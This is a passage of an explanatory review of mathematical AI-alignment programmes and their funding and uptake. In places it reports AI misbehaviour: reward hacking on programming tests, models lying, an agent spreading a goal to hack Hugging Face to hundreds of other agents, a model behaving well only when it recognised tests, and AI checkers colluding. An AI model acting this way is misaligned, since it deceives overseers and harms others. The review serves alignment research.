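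This is a reasonable case for category theory in mixed physical systems. But the programme has postponed its most ambitious work on those systems, and its first large demonstrations will be in computer security, where conventional verification is strongest. A verified firewall would therefore be weak evidence for the categorical approach unless its developers could show that the new tools reduced the work or let them verify something larger. ARIA planned to start the security projects in September 2026. In November, it was still promising on its *Safeguarded AI* page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months", so there are no results yet.

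### Checking the product is not aligning the AI

A commenter on Baez's 2025 post objected that filtering a neural network's output gives too little control, because networks can be deceptive. The commenter thought the real solution was a theory of what happens inside them. Baez answered that Dalrymple was deliberately agnostic about how powerful AI would work, and was designing a way to contain it rather than the AI itself.

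This answer is strong for proof checking, because a small, trusted program can check each step of a proof, however the proof was found and whatever the AI system that found it was trying to achieve. In ARIA's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A deceptive system could refuse to produce a proof or waste its users' time, but it could not make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

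The answer is weaker for the world models and specifications that the proof relies on, which ARIA also wants AI systems to help write. A misaligned system could leave out a dangerous possibility without anyone noticing, and the product could then be unsafe even though the proof was valid. People have to catch such omissions, which becomes harder as the world models get larger. Ammann lists the reliability and alignment of AI models among the programme's open questions, and asks whether one should assume that the most capable AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

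Dalrymple also hopes that ARIA's open-source tools and examples will help developers to train AI systems. Developers often reward a model when its program passes a set of tests, and models learn to pass the tests without doing the task. A proof that the program meets its specification has to cover every case, so it is much harder to cheat. Rewarding proofs would reduce one source of bad behaviour in tasks that have precise specifications, but a model could still exploit a mistake in the specification. It also would not give the model a reason to behave well in tasks that nobody can specify.

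## Organisations, funding and use by AI developers

Safeguarded AI has had a public funder from the start. The other four programmes have depended mostly on private donors, and many of the people involved have moved between the same few organisations.

### MIRI and its reviewers

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins, wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2013, the year of the tiling paper, it took its current name and made agent foundations its main work.

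By 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, was considering whether to support it but could find few people qualified to judge its research. It therefore organised a review of five recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The reviewers included four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research agenda.

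Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy wrote that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced as much in one to three years. One paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its reviewer, and an unfinished paper by Kosoy got very mixed reviews. The advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

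The review did not cover the tiling paper or the theorem about cooperating programs. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent results, preferably by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have helped to write the older ones. The review also hardly covered logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and which only Dewey and Christiano reviewed, after hearing a presentation. MIRI had predicted that, without much more time for discussion, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not its research had made real progress. The prediction was right, but this is not evidence of progress, because the reviewers would also have been unimpressed by an unproductive programme.

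Logical induction later partly changed Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) presents the grant as a sign that Open Philanthropy now had a higher opinion of MIRI's technical work.

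Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. But it had become more convinced of a weaker claim, that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm is reasonable evidence for a claim like that. Open Philanthropy later granted MIRI another $2.65 million over two years (Open Philanthropy 2019).

### Why MIRI gave up the research

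From 2017 to 2020 MIRI put most of its effort into a different set of projects, which needed much more engineering. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed". His judgement did not apply to agent foundations, where the team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it. By 2023 MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and their priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

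In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Soares had set up the team but had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group for which MIRI would handle donations, before deciding to part ways.

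A reader of the newsletter objected that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the remaining problems. A MIRI employee answered that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations. The employee still considered it good that the research existed. So the shortage of time was not the only reason, but nobody in this exchange claimed that the theorems contained an error.

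Abram Demski lost his job in the same decision. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted in August 2024, he reported that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet received a grant, and he asked readers for donations through Patreon.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, started in October 2023 with four people and $145,000. By early 2025 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the year. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct its research.

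Timaeus also set itself a deadline of six to twelve months to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in current frontier models. Two of its projects were with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. One investigated whether singular learning theory could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that had learned the underlying skill. The other examined how far a model's weights could be compressed, which matters for security because compression would leave a thief less data to copy.

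*Compressibility Measures Complexity* addresses the question about compression. The published result closest to a safety improvement is the partial removal of a style bias from reward models. It appeared in 2026, after the deadline, and involved open models rather than frontier ones.

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and several researchers from AISI's Alignment Team founded a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads its research. The founders want to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, in teams whose directors have substantial freedom to choose their research and hire staff.

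The founders' list of areas for possible teams includes singular learning theory, agent foundations, open-source game theory (the study of programs that read each other's code) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check). Category theory is not on the list, though the founders say it could change.

Resolution's founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million. They received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is 320 times as large as the funder's first grant to MIRI, but it covers all of Resolution's research areas and a small budget for grants to others, so its size does not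 indicate how highly the funder values any one programme.

Resolution then set up an agent foundations team. According to Gillen, its members are Garrabrant, Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni and Gillen. Besides the work on trust, they are studying how minds form concepts and looking for better foundations for game theory.

The team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up its research, though Gillen does not know how much it will help. Gillen also worried that Resolution's work on automating research might make AI systems more capable, and says that joining does not mean the team endorses everything else the organisation does. Two years after MIRI parted with them, Garrabrant and Demski are doing the same kind of research with money from Coefficient Giving, which doubted the value of that research in 2016. The grant does not show that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind,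 because it funded an organisation that lets its directors choose their research.

### A home for infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism has always been a much smaller programme. Kosoy worked on it at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli nonprofit whose other work includes biosecurity. ALTER (2024) reported that it was separating this research from the rest of the organisation. It also mentioned new work by participants in MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety, and said it was excited about funding from ARIA. ARIA provided that funding but now lists Kosoy's grant as closed. Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

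### Staff and funders

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates how many people worked on each alignment agenda. Its agendas do not match the five programmes exactly, so the table gives the closest ones, with two mainstream agendas at the bottom for comparison.

| Agenda | Closest programme | Full-time equivalents | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Tiling agents | 1–10 | None |
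| Agent foundations | Several, including logical induction | No estimate | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Infra-Bayesianism | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, AISI, Coefficient Giving |
| Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Singular learning theory | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Compositional safety | 10–100 | Manifund, ARIA, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mila/CIFAR |
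| Sparse coding | None | 50–100 | Nearly everyone, including frontier developers |
| Adjusting models by optimising their outputs | None | More than 500 | Most of the industry |

These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and says that its reviewers are not specialists in most of the subjects. The estimates also predate Resolution.

The two largest estimates for the mathematical programmes are probably too high. The entry on learning dynamics includes research on training that does not use singular learning theory, and Timaeus had only eight people in early 2025. The entry on guaranteed-safe AI lists five outputs for the year, and judging by their titles, none is about category theory. By contrast, the entry on tiling agents names only Demski. Together, the five programmes may well have had fewer than 100 full-time researchers.

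### Contact with frontier developers

Arb Research names no frontier developer among the funders of the five mathematical agendas in the table, but it names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders of research on monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer. Funding is only indirect evidence about use, since a developer can adopt a published method without paying for the research behind it.

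Resolution's founders write that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They are well placed to judge, because Irving helped to establish training on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and several of the others ran Timaeus, one of those nonprofits. But they also had a reason to make the claim, since it supports their case for a large new organisation. The claim covers only the nonprofits' influence on practice, so it does not rule out that a developer has tried one of these methods privately.

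Some links between this research and AI developers are not evidence that the developers use it. Murfet and his co-authors corrected reward models based on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, but anyone can download Gemma and Llama, so the results do not show that Google or Meta uses the method. Arb Research lists Murfet, Hoogland and Roger Grosse among the people who work on data attribution, which means tracing a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. It also lists Grosse among Anthropic's safety researchers, but working on the same problem does not show that the three use the same method.

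So far, AI developers' models have influenced this research more clearly than the research has influenced the developers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contributed to the work on robust bandits, and AI agents contributed to the work on cooperating programs. Resolution plans to build its research around developers' coding agents. It also expects that independent organisations may need good security before developers will let them use the strongest models.

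Level 5 on the scale of uptake is clear evidence of use by a developer. For example, a developer might report local learning coefficients in a system card, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks, or publish an account of how it used susceptibilities to choose training data. AISI's projects with Timaeus would not count even if they succeeded, because AISI does not train frontier models.

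### Where each programme stands

The table gives the highest level for which there is clear evidence. Level 1 is use by other alignment theorists, level 2 is use by academic theorists outside alignment, level 3 is a small working program, and level 4 is measurement of trained networks.

| Programme | Level | Evidence | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 1 | Demski and colleagues proved new results about trust in 2025 | Weaver's 2013 paper could count as level 2 |
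| Modal cooperation | 3 | Duclaux and colleagues checked proofs by computer and simulated populations of programs | The proofs are about simple programs, not trained models |
| Logical induction | 3 | Monastic Academy implemented the algorithm | The example makes only two updates, with traders that the user supplies |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 3 | Aryal and colleagues built agents for bandits and Newcomb's problem | The circle of people is small, and a suitable Bayesian prior often did as well |
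| Singular learning theory | 4 | Ji and colleagues tested it independently on a model with a billion weights | Ordinary curvature explained nearly all of their estimates near the trained weights |
| Compositional safety | 3 | The Topos Institute released CatColab, a public modelling tool | Its new features are for modelling and simulation, not for proving safety |

Four programmes are at level 3, but they are not equally advanced. CatColab is software with regular releases that people can use for their own models, while the logical induction program is a demonstration. At level 2, modal cooperation has a stronger record than logical induction because researchers outside MIRI have extended its theorems.

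### Why money and jobs are weak evidence

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for its 2016 grant to MIRI besides the results of MIRI's research. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, its outlook differed usefully from that of other groups, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought that its own negative assessment of the research might be wrong. The grant was similar in size to what it expected to give some of the better academics in the field, but it warned readers not to conclude that MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs.

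Logical induction was a major reason for the 2017 grant, but the grant was for general support, and MIRI was then moving its main effort to the engineering-heavy projects. The review of logical induction may therefore have helped to fund the research that Soares later judged a failure.

Resolution's founders expect philanthropy for AI safety to grow enormously as money arrives from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market flotation. If they are right, grants to mathematical research could grow without any improvement in the mathematics. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million concern staff and computing, not research results.

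Losing funding or a job is equally weak evidence that the research has failed. The theorems in *Logical Induction* did not change between 2024, when MIRI let Garrabrant go, and 2026, when Resolution hired him. Kosoy and Pathak published their fast algorithms for robust bandits in October 2026, after ARIA had listed Kosoy's grant as closed.

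## What researchers conclude about contributions from mathematicians

Grants and jobs are poor guides to the value of this research, so researchers' arguments for and against it matter more. Many of these arguments depend on whether developers can make AI safe by trial and error.

### Confidence before training

Resolution's founders think the alignment work at AI companies is unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligence before anyone trains it. In their view, the companies mostly react to failures, and their methods can make a model behave well in tests but give no principled reason to expect good behaviour in long, large-scale tasks that nobody can try out beforehand.

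The founders hope to find such reasons in a better scientific understanding of deep learning and in asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training time and data. They want to prove guarantees for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. They would prove these guarantees under assumptions about the training process, not for neural networks themselves, and then try to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

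The resulting confidence would depend partly on experiments. The founders acknowledge that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe outcomes. None of the five programmes has yet produced this kind of confidence about a trained network. The founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has changed frontier deep learning, and they think small organisations will struggle to do the necessary engineering.

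ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* makes a similar argument about certifying AI systems that control physical equipment. Ordinary testing will not be reliable enough, because such systems may find and exploit situations beyond human experience. This is a good reason to doubt tests, but it is also a problem for proofs, because a proof about a mathematical model of the world covers those situations only if somebody included them in the model.

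Hoogland uses the history of steam engines to argue that AI now needs its own thermodynamics. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests, and asked for long-term research into how engines behave at higher pressures and temperatures. Thermodynamics followed some decades later. Hoogland compares today's guardrails to the safety valves and today's evaluations to the pressure tests.

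The history shows that theory can be valuable in the long run, but engineers could use the committee's practical remedies before the theory existed. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, as Resolution's founders think it may, a theory that takes decades will come too late.

### The case for experiments

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, takes the opposite view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He argues that researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend, and that this "will require multiple iterations of empirical experiments". He does not believe that alignment is missing one clever idea.

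Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, expects safeguards to improve step by step along with the models. It also quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso argues that progress is smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

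Leike's optimism comes from watching real models. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that nobody knew whether developers could keep models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Early models trained this way gave cause for concern. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, for example, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Leike now thinks alignment "increasingly looks solvable".

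Trial and error works only if people survive the failures and can diagnose them. Levine mentions a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. Investigators relied on readable transcripts of the agents' reasoning to work out what had happened. So far this supports Leike and Garriga-Alonso, but Levine adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down, which would make later failures harder to diagnose.

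Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to prefer experiments after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures its progress on practical test tasks. It had spent much of 2024 improving how closely the autoencoders reproduced a network's activations, without knowing how close was close enough. It learned more when it tested the prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and found it mostly wrong.

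By this standard, the best evidence for singular learning theory's methods is the reward-model experiment, which had a practical goal and could have failed to meet it. The correlations between the local learning coefficient (LLC) and other quantities are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how strong a correlation has to be for the LLC to be useful in alignment.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a success on a frontier model. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They used no theorem about agents or learning. But the case supports Resolution's worry, since the original test results were wrong about how the model would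 behave elsewhere.

In the comments under the article, Richard Ngo objected that demanding a practical plan steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from incremental work. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

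Newton and Darwin are cases where curiosity succeeded, so they don't show how often it fails. Ngo's argument is a reason to support some open-ended research, but it doesn't help in choosing between infra-Bayesianism and logical induction. A few years without practical results cannot refute the argument.

### Four ways that a theory of agents could help

Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for MIRI's work on idealised agents, which its defenders and critics had often run together.

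| Argument | What the research must deliver | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for AI safety | It may advance AI capabilities more than safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and an inexact theory may be too remote from real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced AI system | No such theory may exist, or it may be too costly to apply |
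| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict how any AI system will act | The objections to precise specification apply, and the goal is more demanding |

The claim that this research is incidentally useful is the easiest to defend, because it does not require the research to be better than other safety work. The theorems about cooperating programs already support this claim, since they identified a way for AI systems that are supposed to check each other to collude instead. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, made this kind of argument for research on decision theory. But Dai also worried that such research could advance AI capabilities faster than alignment, and gave this as a reason for stopping.

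MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski wrote in 2018 that "AI safety work seems fairly hopeless while still so radically confused" about agency and rationality. Yudkowsky compared building advanced AI without such understanding to aiming a rocket at the Moon without calculus. This conflicts with Hoogland's steam engine analogy, because engineers built working engines long before they had a theory of heat. Which analogy fits AI depends largely on whether developers will get more than one attempt.

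Yudkowsky also expected that any technique used in a safe AI system would have a very simple core, and that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly. The tiling work fits this expectation. The Löbian obstacle can be explained in a few sentences, but the repairs that use countdowns and assertibility are elaborate, and few people have used them.

Deconfusion is hard to test. Perhaps the best evidence of its value is that every expert Critch asked about two FairBots got the answer wrong, so the theorem corrected a mistake that informed people made. Nobody has yet shown that correcting it helped anyone align a model. Ngo objected in 2020 that research on machine learning safety also reduces confusion, so defenders of agent foundations need to show that their route is better.

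The argument from precise specification requires a theory that other theories can build on, as a theory of markets can build on an account of individual preferences, and a theory of inflation on a theory of markets. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise for this. Within mathematics, the work on cooperation does better than Shah predicts, because Critch built on Barasz and colleagues, and Duclaux and colleagues built on both. But the work is difficult to extend to trained models, because they don't choose their actions by searching for proofs.

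Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy, in which case an elegant theory would leave out much of what matters. Dewey objected in 2017 that AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction were close to MIRI's research but did not seem to have been useful for real AI systems. Since then, programmers have run logical induction and infra-Bayesian agents, but only on very small problems, which supports Dewey's objection.

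Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the argument from prediction, although some critics attacked MIRI as if it had. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, did make it. He wants a theory that is predictive in the way statistical mechanics is. Physicists who know the laws of quantum mechanics could in principle calculate how a gas behaves, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to do it.

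Resolution's current work is best described as deconfusion. Gillen observes that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have not seen and use that reasoning in their designs, while AI developers cannot. The agent foundations team wants theory that lets people ask more precise questions about a superintelligence that has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. But clearer concepts can take decades to develop, and Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

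### Why singular learning theory went furthest

One explanation for the unequal uptake is that researchers could estimate singular learning theory's central quantity in existing networks, and that mathematicians worked alongside people who trained such networks. On the technical side, Levine points out that the sampler used to estimate this quantity is gradient descent with added noise, so a machine learning engineer can run it with familiar tools and without algebraic geometry. No comparable method exists for FairBot's proof search or a logical inductor's prices.

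Watanabe published the basis of the estimator in 2012, but Lau and colleagues did not adapt it to individual trained networks until 2023. The gap suggests that a usable method was not enough on its own. Somebody first had to see that the theory might matter for alignment and find people who could apply it.

The explanation is partly circular, however. Level 4 on the scale of uptake consists of measuring trained networks, so a theory about trained networks can reach it more directly than a theory of ideal agents or a modelling tool. The explanation may also give the learning coefficient too much credit. Ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all the LLC estimates near the trained weights in Pythia-1B. The reward-model experiment sampled nearby weights but didn't use the LLC, so the sampling method may turn out to be more useful than the quantity it was designed to estimate.

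Timing is a rival explanation. Tiling agents (2013) and logical induction (2016) came before large language models, whereas the alignment work on singular learning theory began when anyone could download and study them. But Safeguarded AI started even later and is still at level 3. Funding explains less, because Timaeus began with far less money than Safeguarded AI. Starting from a mature mathematical theory is not enough either, since provability logic is older than singular learning theory.

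The choice of problem is a stronger rival explanation. Singular learning theory is about what today's training methods produce, whereas the other programmes are about how an ideal agent should reason or how to certify a design. Kosoy deliberately gave deep learning theory a low priority. Researchers who studied trained networks could also check their measurements against circuits that others had already found, such as the induction circuit. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about measurement, because researchers can only measure systems that exist.

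A theory of idealised agents with measurable consequences would help to separate the competing explanations. Levine describes one such result by Richens, Everitt and Abel. They proved that if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who knows its policy can calculate how its actions change its environment. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n sequential steps, so it halves when n quadruples. If experimenters take up results like this one but not theories without measurable consequences, measurability will look like the better explanation.

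Five cases cannot decide the matter. All five programmes survived long enough to attract attention, while people who tried a mathematical idea for a few months and gave up leave little trace. The mathematicians in these programmes also chose the work themselves. The cases are not independent, since Demski, Garrabrant and a few others appear in more than one. Only one programme has reached level 4, so any feature unique to it could explain why.

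Other mathematical approaches might also change the pattern. Resolution lists complexity theory for designing debates and computational mechanics as a theory of learning. Levine describes natural latents, conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. A fair comparison would also need to include non-mathematical programmes of the same age and size, many of which have presumably never affected a frontier model.

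### When AI proves the theorems

Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He has stopped taking graduate students and turned to AI safety. He thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of AI agents behave and prove that they will not act in unintended ways. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI. Any contribution he makes to alignment there may come through the company's own research rather than any of the five programmes.

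AI models already do some of the mathematical work in these programmes. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes more valuable. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

The history of logical induction supports these conclusions, since the decisive step was to define good prices as those that no efficient trader can exploit. By contrast, researchers who study cooperation between programs still lack a formal definition of "robust".

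Levine gives a hypothetical example of what goes wrong without a good definition. An AI tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof, but of a weaker statement than the mathematician needed. A proof checker would accept it, because the error is in the description of what the tool was supposed to do. Faster proofs would not help, and could lead people further in the wrong direction before they noticed.

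How much mathematicians can contribute depends on how many alignment problems are ready for them to work on. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Xiaoyu He, who thinks that many of the unsolved problems are "substantively mathematical". The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute announced that Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson would organise a period of research on neural networks in late 2025. According to the announcement, many mathematicians wanted to contribute but lacked a clear entry point, so a main aim was to find good questions.

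Several people in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, an online discussion, doubt that such questions are easy to supply. One thinks many problems in agent foundations are either ill-defined or too hard, partly because it is difficult to prove anything general about programs. One ill-defined problem is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Somebody first has to decide which properties such reasoning should have, and that takes philosophy. Another participant thinks alignment as a whole is more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one. If they are right, automated proof will speed up only the last stage of the work.

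AI models have also begun to propose questions. Levine reports in the same discussion that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, in eight research agendas, while the survey for mathematicians was being written. The number of pages is not evidence that the problems are good. Resolution's founders think that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers, but that machines will be able to acquire it.

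For now, the founders want to use theory to filter the output of automated research. Models can produce many plausible but wrong ideas, and proofs and experiments catch different mistakes. The founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but admit that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof will leave something to test. In the bracket experiment, for example, only measurement revealed that one intervention had lowered an LLC it was supposed to raise.

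*Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) is more hopeful about the profession. It argues that precise language and abstraction are as important as ever, and that mathematicians should actively help shape the technology. For alignment, this argument is strong for as long as people are better than AI models at choosing definitions, which will not be long if Tsimerman's forecast is right.

### Whether to take part

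Some mathematicians question whether they should work on AI at all. In the comments under his post on Safeguarded AI, Baez writes that he is glad ARIA pays category theorists to work on safety, since this is on average safer than having them make AI more powerful. He adds that they could also stay out of AI, or apply their mathematics to something more clearly beneficial. Baez helps develop mathematics for software that models epidemics.

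Baez's difficulty is that general mathematics is easy to reuse. The work on combining systems that he uses for epidemics also helped to inspire the double operadic theory. He is reluctant to develop powerful mathematics and leave others to decide how it is used, because he sees that as avoiding responsibility. He wavers between steering it towards good uses and avoiding it when the possible harm is large. Working only on harmless subjects, such as the mathematics of music, would feel to him like shirking.

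In his reply, Capucci agreed with Baez that category theorists work at a level of abstraction where nobody can rule out harmful uses, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that withdrawing from practical concerns would waste the privilege and resources society has given mathematicians. He thinks they should instead encourage good applications, such as balancing electricity grids, and be politically active.

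The programme's history shows a weakness in both positions. Baez stayed out, but his published work still contributed to the programme, so abstaining prevents little once the mathematics is public. Capucci took part, but ARIA decided to move the applications from physical systems to computer security. Mathematicians inside a programme can argue for good uses, but the funder and later users make most of the choices.

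The same concern applies outside category theory. Hoogland points out that developers use the same training techniques for alignment and for capabilities. A theory that lets them control what a network learns could therefore also help them make it more capable, or give it goals that most people would not want. The risk is greatest for mathematics that works on trained networks, and smallest for theorems about idealised agents that nobody has managed to apply.
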